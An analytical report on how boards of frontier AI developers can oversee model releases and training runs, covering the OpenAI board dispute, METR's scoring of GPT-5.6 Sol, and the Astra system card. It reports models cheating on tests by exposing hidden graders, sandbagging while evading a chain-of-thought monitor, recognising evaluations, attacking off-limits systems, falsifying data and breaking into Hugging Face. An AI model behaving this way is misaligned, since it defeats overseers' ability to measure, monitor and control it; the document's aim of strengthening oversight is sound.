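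Neither Mascellino's account nor the White House statement in CNA's report defines an independent committee. OpenAI could present the SSC as one, but it is a committee of the Foundation's board, and most of its members in 2025 were also directors of the company. Anthropic could propose Narasimhan and Liddell as members, but the trust appointed them. At Meta, a director might pass the usual tests of independence and still need Zuckerberg's votes to stay on the board.

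The two accounts also don't specify whether the committee can stop work. A duty to ensure that the company fixes problems might allow the committee to insist that training wait until engineers have repaired a faulty control, or it might equally mean asking for an update at the next meeting. If the committee and the chief executive disagreed about whether a flaw was serious enough to interrupt a training run, the full board would have to decide, and at a founder-controlled company the founder can replace the board.

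## How management's account reaches the board and where it can mislead

Directors' power to halt a release is useful only if they learn that something is wrong. Most of what they learn about a model starts in a test log they will never read, which several people summarize and interpret before the board meets. Even if everyone does this honestly, the directors can end up with a false impression.

### From the test log to the boardroom

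Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's computers. An evaluation team builds a simulated corporate network and lets the model attack it 200 times. The model gets in six times, and in two of those attempts it first switches off the network's monitoring software without being asked. The example is invented, but any large developer has to take steps like the ones that follow.

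The measurement already depends on the team's choices. Computing time costs money, so the team may have limited how long the model could work on each attempt. The team may also have tested a version from two weeks before the end of training. A longer limit or the final version might have produced twenty break-ins instead of six.

The team's manager then condenses the log into a one-page summary. "The model succeeded in 3% of attempts" is accurate, but it leaves out that six successes in 200 attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 6%. The summary may also leave out the disabled monitoring software, probably the most important fact in the log for a director, because the team set out to count break-ins and its template has no space for anything else.

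Next, someone compares the figure with the capability threshold in the company's safety framework. Suppose the framework requires stronger safeguards for a model that can "reliably" break into corporate networks. A model that succeeds 3% of the time is not reliable, so it falls below the threshold. The comparison turns an uncertain estimate into a plain "no", and that result depends on the word "reliably", which the company chose. But at a 3% success rate, an attacker who runs the model a thousand times would still break in about thirty times.

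An internal advisory group then recommends release with some extra monitoring. Two of its seven members wanted a longer test, but they did not feel strongly enough to hold up the launch, so the written recommendation mentions no disagreement. Since the model is below the threshold, the chief executive's office lists the release as an agenda item for directors to note and gives it ten minutes after the financial results.

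At the briefing, the chief executive truthfully tells the board that the model came in below every threshold and that the safety group supports release. A director who asks whether anyone disagreed may hear about the two members who wanted more testing. Nobody is likely to ask about the monitoring software, because nobody in the room has heard of it. Working back through the log would take time and staff, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had no permanent staff when 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* described it.

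A rule that requires managers to send specified results to the board helps with the agenda and the briefing. It helps much less with the measurement and the summary, because managers could follow the rule perfectly and still send directors a page that was already missing the crucial fact.

### When everyone seems to agree that the risk is low

Hearing that leaders and staff are all comfortable with a model can mislead a director, even if it is reasonable to find this reassuring. After many of OpenAI's safety researchers had left, someone answering an online question about the company's directors urged them to take three possibilities seriously: the technology might carry big risks; the leaders might not believe in those risks, or might play them down because it suited them; and discussion inside the company might look one-sided because most of the people who were especially worried had already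 left, for reasons unrelated to how good their judgement was.

The writer admitted to guessing about OpenAI's culture. The argument is that directors who already trust leaders' judgement will often find their reasons sensible, so directors need to raise questions that the leaders would not put on the agenda. This holds even if OpenAI is not unusually bad. The writer also suggested asking for costly signals, which are actions that an organisation without a real commitment to safety would not think worth imitating.

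When the most worried people leave a company, the remaining staff are less worried on average. This is called evaporative cooling, because a liquid cools in a similar way as its fastest molecules escape. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers are worried about a model and 20 of those 30 resign. The worried share falls from 30% to 12.5% (10 of 80), even though nobody has run a new test and none of the remaining researchers has changed their mind. The chance that a director who talks to five randomly chosen researchers meets nobody who is worried rises from 16% to 50%.

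In this simple case, a director could correct the error by finding out how many people had left and what they thought. Real departures are harder to interpret, because people also leave for better pay or to start companies, and those who leave out of worry may be wrong. But if some left because of something they saw at work, the director has reason to be more worried than before, even though the remaining staff have become calmer as a group.

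Rosie Campbell's departure from OpenAI shows how this can happen without a dispute over a particular danger. She worked on the team that studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. She testified in federal court in Oakland that OpenAI told her in late 2024 it would dissolve the team (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The company had already disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control, in May 2024. OpenAI let Campbell and her teammates look for other jobs in the company, but she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. She left, so a director who surveyed the remaining staff afterward would not have heard from her.

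Leaders' assurances need a similar correction. How far an assurance should change a director's mind depends on what the leaders would have said if the risk had been high. For example, a director might think there is a 20% chance that a model is high-risk. Candid leaders might call the risk acceptable 95% of the time when it is low, and 20% of the time when it is high because honest people miss things. In 100 such cases, they would give the assurance in 76 of the 80 low-risk cases and 4 of the 20 high-risk ones. That makes 80 assurances, of which 4 are mistaken, so hearing one should cut the director's estimate from 20% to 5%.

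Now suppose the leaders would call the risk acceptable 90% of the time even when it was high. They would give the assurance in 18 of the 20 high-risk cases, and 18 of their 94 assurances would be mistaken. The director's estimate should fall only to about 19%, so the director has learned almost nothing from the presentation. This could happen without anyone lying, through optimism or a summary that left out the fact about the monitoring software.

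Directors seldom know how candid their company's leaders are. A director who thinks candid and less candid leaders equally likely should lower the estimated chance that an approved release is high-risk to about 13%. The leaders' record offers some evidence of their candor. If one release in five is high-risk, and the releases are independent of each other, candid leaders would approve ten in a row only about 11% of the time, compared with about 54% for less candid leaders. An unbroken run of assurances should therefore make a director somewhat suspicious, although the leaders could fairly reply that the models were safer than the director assumed.

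### Why a stricter board may hear less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) shows how an obvious remedy, appointing tougher, more independent directors, could backfire. Boards both advise and monitor chief executives, and both jobs depend on information that the chief executive has. Sharing it gets him better advice but also makes it easier for the directors to overrule him, so he may share less with a tougher board.

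In the model, a firm must choose one project, and the chief executive's favourite differs somewhat from the one that would be best for shareholders. He also values being the person who decides. The working-paper version, Adams and Ferreira (2005), derives the condition under which he shares what he knows. In simplified form, he does so only if

A ≥ p × L

where A is the value to him of better advice, p is how much more likely an informed board is to take the decision out of his hands, and L is his net loss when it does. That loss is the value he places on control, less what he gains because an informed board at least chooses well. In the model, p rises in proportion to the board's independence.

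Suppose A is 2 and L is 10. The chief executive shares everything if doing so adds at most 20 percentage points to the chance that the board overrules him. If the board is so strict that sharing would add more than that, he shares nothing. Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board, which uses its power less but knows more. The case for a friendly board strengthens as his information advantage grows, because the directors would know little without his help. *Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes a different model that also predicts friendly boards where the chief executive starts with a significant information advantage. That advantage is very large at a frontier developer, which is a problem for anyone who wants a safety committee to confront management.

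Adams and Ferreira's baseline model measures success by value to shareholders, so it doesn't show that AI developers should have friendly boards. A board that rarely intervenes could serve shareholders well while exposing everyone else to serious risk. Adams and Ferreira also acknowledge that it would be difficult to test how much managers share with their boards.

Their result also depends on the assumption that directors cannot punish silence. In a footnote, Adams and Ferreira explain that directors spend limited time at the firm and may not know what information they need. This is less of a problem when a safety framework lists the tests the company must run. Directors who know that a hacking test is required before each release can demand the results and treat a failure to provide them as misconduct. But they cannot demand to hear about a surprise like the disabled monitoring software,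 so disclosure would still depend on the goodwill of the people who knew.

Another option is to separate advising from monitoring, as some European countries do with two-tier boards. The chief executive then has one less reason to keep things from his advisers, because consulting them doesn't help the people who monitor him. Committees can achieve some of the same separation, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does in part, although it overlaps with the company's board. The monitors would still need compulsory reports or sources of their own, because separation gives the chief executive no new reason to tell them anything.

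### What OpenAI's directors said they had not been told

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman. Its public statement said that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Four directors made the decision: Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board.

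Toner gave some examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), she said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied to the board. Altman replied that he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a detailed post that is fairly sympathetic to Altman, compares her examples with his and OpenAI's answers.

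Toner said that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 from Twitter. Altman does not appear to dispute this, but he said that OpenAI had regarded the launch as a low-key research release, that the underlying model had already been available for about eight months, and that he had talked with the board a great deal about release plans. Staff also expected little, and the highest guess in an office betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. The post reports finding no public evidence that the board had a rule requiring notice of launches. This makes it hard to call the omission misconduct, but it also means the directors had left Altman to decide what was important enough to tell them.

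Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI said that it had put the fund in his name because that was the quickest way to start, that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary, and that he had no personal financial interest in the fund. By April 2024 he no longer owned it. His earlier ownership is undisputed, but OpenAI's reply does not explain why the directors did not know about it.

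The complaint that mattered most for AI risk was that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Toner said this made it basically impossible for directors to know how well those processes worked. She gave no example in the interview, but the journalist Keach Hagey later described one in a book about OpenAI. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from the book, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. If this is accurate, directors could easily have checked what Altman told them by asking for the committee's written decisions.

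Toner also accused Altman of lying to other directors to get her off the board. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. The post collects press reports, based on unnamed sources, that Altman told directors that McCauley wanted Toner to go. McCauley reportedly called this "absolutely false". Some of the reports describe a misleading impression rather than an outright lie. Sutskever later testified that he too had supported Toner's removal at least at one point, but the dispute is over whether Altman misrepresented McCauley's view.

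### Sutskever's memo

By then the independent directors had another source in Sutskever, who had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year and had confided in Toner. At the directors' request, he put together a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records his October 2025 testimony that he sent the memo only to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, in a disappearing email, because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them.

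The directors had gone around the chief executive to Sutskever, a senior colleague who knew the company well. That is sensible when a board doubts what it hears, but his account also depended on what others chose to share with him. Most or all of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. He repeated her explanation of why Altman left the start-up investor Y Combinator, which she had attributed to another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he had not checked it with Lightcap. He also repeated a claim about Brockman's departure from an earlier employer without asking Brockman. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he said it had not occurred to him.

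The memo did suggest people for the directors to interview. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed this up, and he recalled no discussion with other directors about doing so. The directors had stopped depending on Altman's account partly by relying on Murati's. Sutskever said he had learned no facts since then that changed his view, but had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. Second-hand knowledge, he said, is "an invitation for further investigation". He called the process rushed and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

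### Altman's return and the WilmerHale review

The directors did not foresee how the dismissal would affect OpenAI. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. Instead, they threatened to leave, investors put heavy pressure on the board, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman and the entire OpenAI team. Executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it would be consistent.

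The directors also held brief talks that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea, and practical obstacles soon ended it. He then signed a letter supporting Altman's reinstatement. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman has said he at first meant to accept his dismissal and that others fought back. The New Yorker's 2026 investigation gives a different account, as Zvi points out in *OpenAI #16*.

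The revolt is poor evidence about whether Altman had been candid, because the directors had given employees almost no reasons, and Sutskever said he had shown the memo to nobody at the company, except possibly Murati, before sending it. But the revolt does show that a board's legal power over a chief executive may achieve little if the directors cannot explain why they are using it.

OpenAI's new directors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers then chose the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons, and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. The firm also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a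 full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. This finding is compatible with Toner's complaint, because directors who stop believing the chief executive about safety processes lose much of their ability to judge safety, even if they have no evidence that any product is dangerous.

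The summary does not settle whether Altman lied. The finding that his conduct did not mandate removal could mean that the accusations were false, or that they were true but the board was still free to keep him. Toner and McCauley complained in the Economist that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify the conclusion. Taylor and Summers replied that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Companies often keep such reports private, and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence. Still, the directors who chose what to put in the summary had also decided to keep Altman.

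### The testimony in *Musk v. Altman*

Most of the main figures testified under oath in April and May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. OpenAI argued that he was mainly trying to undermine a competitor to his own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

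McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and that other people at OpenAI were copying Altman's dishonesty. Toner said the decision followed a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause (Fortune, 2026). Murati described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever confirmed what he had written in his memo. According to The Mendocino Voice, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told Altman that these four witnesses had accused him of lying to or misleading them, and Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree.

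This is much better evidence than the anonymous quotations of 2023. Murati's testimony matters most, because she was the source of so much of the memo and has now given her account under oath. But the four witnesses' accounts are not fully independent. Sutskever had relied heavily on Murati, and Toner and McCauley had read his memo, though they could also describe at first hand what Altman had told the board. Sutskever also had mixed interests, because he had founded a rival company but still held a financial stake in OpenAI, which he thought was probably paying his lawyers.

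At trial, the jury decided after about two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, so neither ruled on the merits of the dispute, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The case then headed to appeal, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested*.

One of the untested claims was that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He had no first-hand knowledge of the events and was giving an opinion on facts that Molo had asked him to assume.

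Sutskever's memo had covered the same episode, using screenshots from Murati. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, the company's safety review board. He said he did not know. He also did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, although in 2023 he had thought he knew. Before voting to dismiss Altman, the directors could probably have found out from the review board's records whether it had reviewed the model.

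## Judging whether a model is safe to release

Directors can fairly easily find out whether a safety review took place, because reviews leave records. They also have to judge whether the review gives them good enough reason to release the model, which is much harder.

### The parts of a release decision

The case for a release usually has five parts. Capability tests measure what dangerous things the model can do. Thresholds sort the results into levels, each of which requires certain safeguards. Safeguard tests measure how well the model's refusals, and the filters and monitors around it, withstand attempts to bypass them. Outside organisations repeat or extend some of these tests. Management then states what risk remains and why the company should accept it.

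An early mistake can make the conclusion wrong even if every later step goes well. If the capability tests miss an ability, the company places the model in too low a level, builds safeguards for that level, and tests those safeguards against the wrong attacks.

| Part of the case | What any director can check | What takes an expert | What nobody can yet establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Which version the team tested, when, and for how long | Whether the team got the best out of the model | The most the model could do |
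| Thresholds | Whether the wording, the cut-off or the tests have changed since the last release | Whether a test is a good stand-in for the real danger | The level of ability at which serious harm becomes likely |
| Safeguard tests | Which known failures remain open | Whether the attackers had enough skill and access | That no successful attack exists |
| Outside tests | Who did the testing, for how many days, and what they could not finish | Whether the results support management's reading of them | How the model behaves in situations nobody has tried |
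| Remaining risk | Whether the statement names specific dangers and the person who accepted them | Whether the estimate follows from the evidence | The true chance of a catastrophe |

Much of what an ordinary director can check consists of dates, names and documents. When nobody can answer a question, directors should expect management to say so. For example, no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the model's launch, describes the company's test results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more.

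### One model with three scores

Even an accurate test result can depend heavily on what the testers decide to count. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to measure how good OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at software tasks. It used the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can keep running.

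METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Models generally succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR can fit a curve to the results and find the task length at which success falls to 50%. But METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests that would grade its work.

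Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds in three without cheating, fails in three and cheats in four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon is probably below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is probably longer. If the testers throw out the cheating runs, the rate is 50%, but it is based on only six attempts. These numbers are invented, but METR faced the same choice about how to count cheating.

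METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, when it counted cheating as failure, as it normally does. Transformer's comparison based on that figure puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos in capability. A board shown only that figure would therefore see little reason to ask for new safeguards.

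Counting the cheating runs as successes gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. A board shown only that figure might want to halt the release, thinking the model could take over whole research projects. Leaving the cheating runs out gave an estimate of 71 hours, which was based on the least data, though it may look like a sensible compromise. Its confidence interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

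METR considered none of the three figures robust. An executive could have truthfully reported any one of them to the board without mentioning the cheating, which may have been the most useful finding for a director.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores OpenAI had given it. That is reasonable, but weaker than a direct measurement. When METR earlier judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement, it could at least estimate the model's time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes.

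METR also found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways and that OpenAI caught it, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. But METR warned that it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI's next flagship model did misbehave much less in most of the company's tests.

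### How dangerous was GPT-6 Astra?

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation and declared the safeguards good enough for release, which began two days later.

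A model reaches the Critical level if it can find previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks on them without human help. Hardened systems are those with strong protections against attack. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. This was its most impressive score but not the best evidence of its ability, because its training data may have included information about some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra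 did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

OpenAI's security experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours it broke into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the official release's protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. Astra gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account in less than 12 hours.

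Irregular, an outside security lab, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" category. An executive who wanted to keep Astra below Critical could have emphasised these results and argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, but a board that heard only the final level would not have known that it depended on a judgement.

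The biological tests left even more room for judgement. OpenAI retired two of its three earlier tests for the Critical level and added three new ones. One reason was that, in a retired test, some versions of the model had worked out the number of right answers from the name of a variable. OpenAI set provisional thresholds for the new set of tests using internal discussion and, for most of them, a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short of all four thresholds. The conclusion that it is below the Critical level may well be right, but OpenAI changed most of the tests in the same release in which it reported these results.

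The scoring method also made a large difference on one of the tests for the lower, High level. Astra scored 63% on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% threshold, but it had refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the cautious choice.

### Did the safeguards justify the release?

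OpenAI's framework allows the company to release a model rated Critical if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI judged that the safeguards met this standard, but *Path to Astra* gives no probability or other number to define "sufficiently". A director's decision therefore depends mostly on what counts as sufficient.

The safeguards have to stop criminals from using Astra for attacks. OpenAI tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Additional filters back up the refusals, and four private firms that attacked the system found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI also planned to limit the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers at launch.

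They also have to stop Astra from doing damage that nobody asked for. OpenAI added a monitor that can interrupt the model. When the monitor flags an action, ChatGPT users may be able to review that action, but a task running through OpenAI's developer interface stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that the monitor can miss things and harm can occur before it intervenes.

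On most of OpenAI's own tests, Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked off-limits systems in 55% of runs when its assigned task was too hard, while Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated how each model would handle 54,218 tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged seriously unwanted behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

But Astra had also become harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In one experiment, researchers told each model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time, but missed Astra about nine times in ten. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably".

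This does not show that Astra deceives people without being told to. Monitors with access to its actions as well as its reasoning were much better at catching sabotage, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. However, in another experiment, when researchers told Astra only that a monitor would read its reasoning, it wrote less and the monitor caught fewer of its attacks.

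Astra's good results may therefore mean that OpenAI's training made the model safer, or that the model became better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. In the simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This only somewhat favours the first explanation, because a model could have suspected a test without writing that down, and OpenAI could not exclude those cases.

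### What the outside testers found

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not think the low rates were substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the testing period was short and about half of Astra's runs at the highest effort setting contained signs that it had identified the task as a test. A board that saw only the comparison would probably find it very reassuring.

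The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra in simulations of difficult hacking challenges where internet access appeared to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge. Some of these were supply-chain attacks, which slip malicious code into software that other people use. In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive the developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, so AISI could not say how it would act in a real one.

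Earlier models had already acted outside their permitted scope in AISI's own testing. After declaring a security incident, AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 such actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

### Who cleared Astra, and what they may have read

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) condenses the long system card into seven points and shows what a busy reader would have learned on launch day. OpenAI deserves some credit for stating plainly in the fifth point that Astra had become harder to monitor. But the overview leaves out Apollo's doubts, AISI's simulated attacks and the signs that Astra recognised tests. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the full card to stress that finding no failures in its tests did not prove the model reliable elsewhere. Directors should have heard this caveat before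 the release, and perhaps they did.

The system card gives only a brief account of who made the decision. An internal report on the safeguards informed a recommendation by the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. This account does not mention the Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back a release, and neither do the two announcements that preceded the launch or the *Safety overview*. The committee's job is broad enough to cover the decision. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that it deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" (Fortune, 2025).

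The public does not know whether the committee approved Astra, attached conditions or simply did not object. Committee members had only two days between the Critical designation and the release, though they may have followed the evidence since early August. The Trump administration also reviewed Astra before its release. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called this a "productive process", but a director would need to know what the reviewers found.

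### Questions to ask before a release

Directors can question a release properly without rerunning any tests. They could start with six questions and can check some of the answers without relying on management.

1. How hard did the testers try to draw out the model's abilities? Directors can ask for the time limits, the computing budget and the best result under any setup, all of which the test logs should record. Astra's first browser attack took 29 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. An expert would have to say whether the effort was enough.

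2. Could the model have recognised the test? The company can count how often the model's written reasoning mentions being tested, and show the results with those runs removed. A director can ask an outside tester for the same count. Nobody can yet rule out that a model recognised a test without writing it down.

3. Has any threshold, test or interpretation changed since the last release? This is the easiest answer to check, because a director can put the two sets of documents side by side. If something has changed, the director should ask who proposed it and whether they had already seen the new model's score.

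4. How long did the outside testers have, and what did they not finish? Directors can ask the testers directly. AISI, for example, did not complete its tests of how well monitors would work when Astra carried out longer tasks with tools. Management's summary might truthfully report that AISI had tested the model and leave this out.

5. Who disagreed, and why? Directors can read the written recommendation and any comments on it, then speak to the people who ran the tests without their managers present. They can confirm that someone objected, but they can never be sure that nobody did. Some staff may have kept quiet, and others may have left.

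6. What result would have led to "no"? A director can check the answer only if the company wrote it down before the tests. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the driverless-car company applies before major changes such as moving into a new area. OpenAI has promised something similar for monitoring. It wrote in Astra's system card that it would not accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it did not say there what the limit was. The Safety and Security Committee could ask for that limit in writing before anyone tests the next model.

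## Judging training runs and security measures

A release has a launch date, so someone has to decide whether to go ahead, but a training run and the testing and internal use alongside it can continue for months without a comparable decision point. Directors who want a say in these activities have to choose for themselves when to decide and what evidence to demand.

### What a launch review misses

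The public knows little about board intervention, and what it does know concerns releases. In 2025, Zico Kolter would not say whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had ever held back a model. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, he later testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had delayed other models too.

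That power was no use against the most serious known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Even a perfect review of every launch would therefore not have covered it.

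Problems during training can also become part of the model. A model that earns a reward by getting round a restriction becomes more likely to try it again. When OpenAI reviewed old records after the attack, it found that agents had probed off-limits systems more and more often over part of a training run that contributed to the prototype. By then, closing the gaps in the network could not undo what the model had learned.

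OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use of a model by the company's own staff exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. That was a sensible response, but a director who had read only the earlier test results would have thought the model better behaved than it was.

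The company's written rules also focus on deployment. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, and only a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU code, applies to models deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

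### When a board could insist on a decision

A board could require its approval before any training run above a certain size. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so the directors would be approving the conditions of the run: what the model will be able to access, who will monitor it, and what would make the company stop the run.

Directors can ask some of the most useful questions without technical training. ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An attempted break-out in May had also begun with an impossible task, in which an agent needed files from the internet but had no internet access. A director could have asked how many tasks the model had no honest way to complete, and what it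 tended to do when it got stuck.

The board could also make decisions at checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, but it is hard to decide which ones should trigger a review. The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) described a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to make companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text.

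Perplexity is convenient because a company can track it throughout a run. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its own internal code, which outsiders cannot check. A board that relied on perplexity alone could miss much of what reinforcement learning adds, so it would also need dangerous-capability tests at fixed intervals.

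The move from research to internal deployment is a natural third decision point, since employees then give the model real work and wider access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI's decisions about whether the protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. The word "may" leaves open which decisions the directors see. A board could make this review and oversight mandatory for the company's most capable models.

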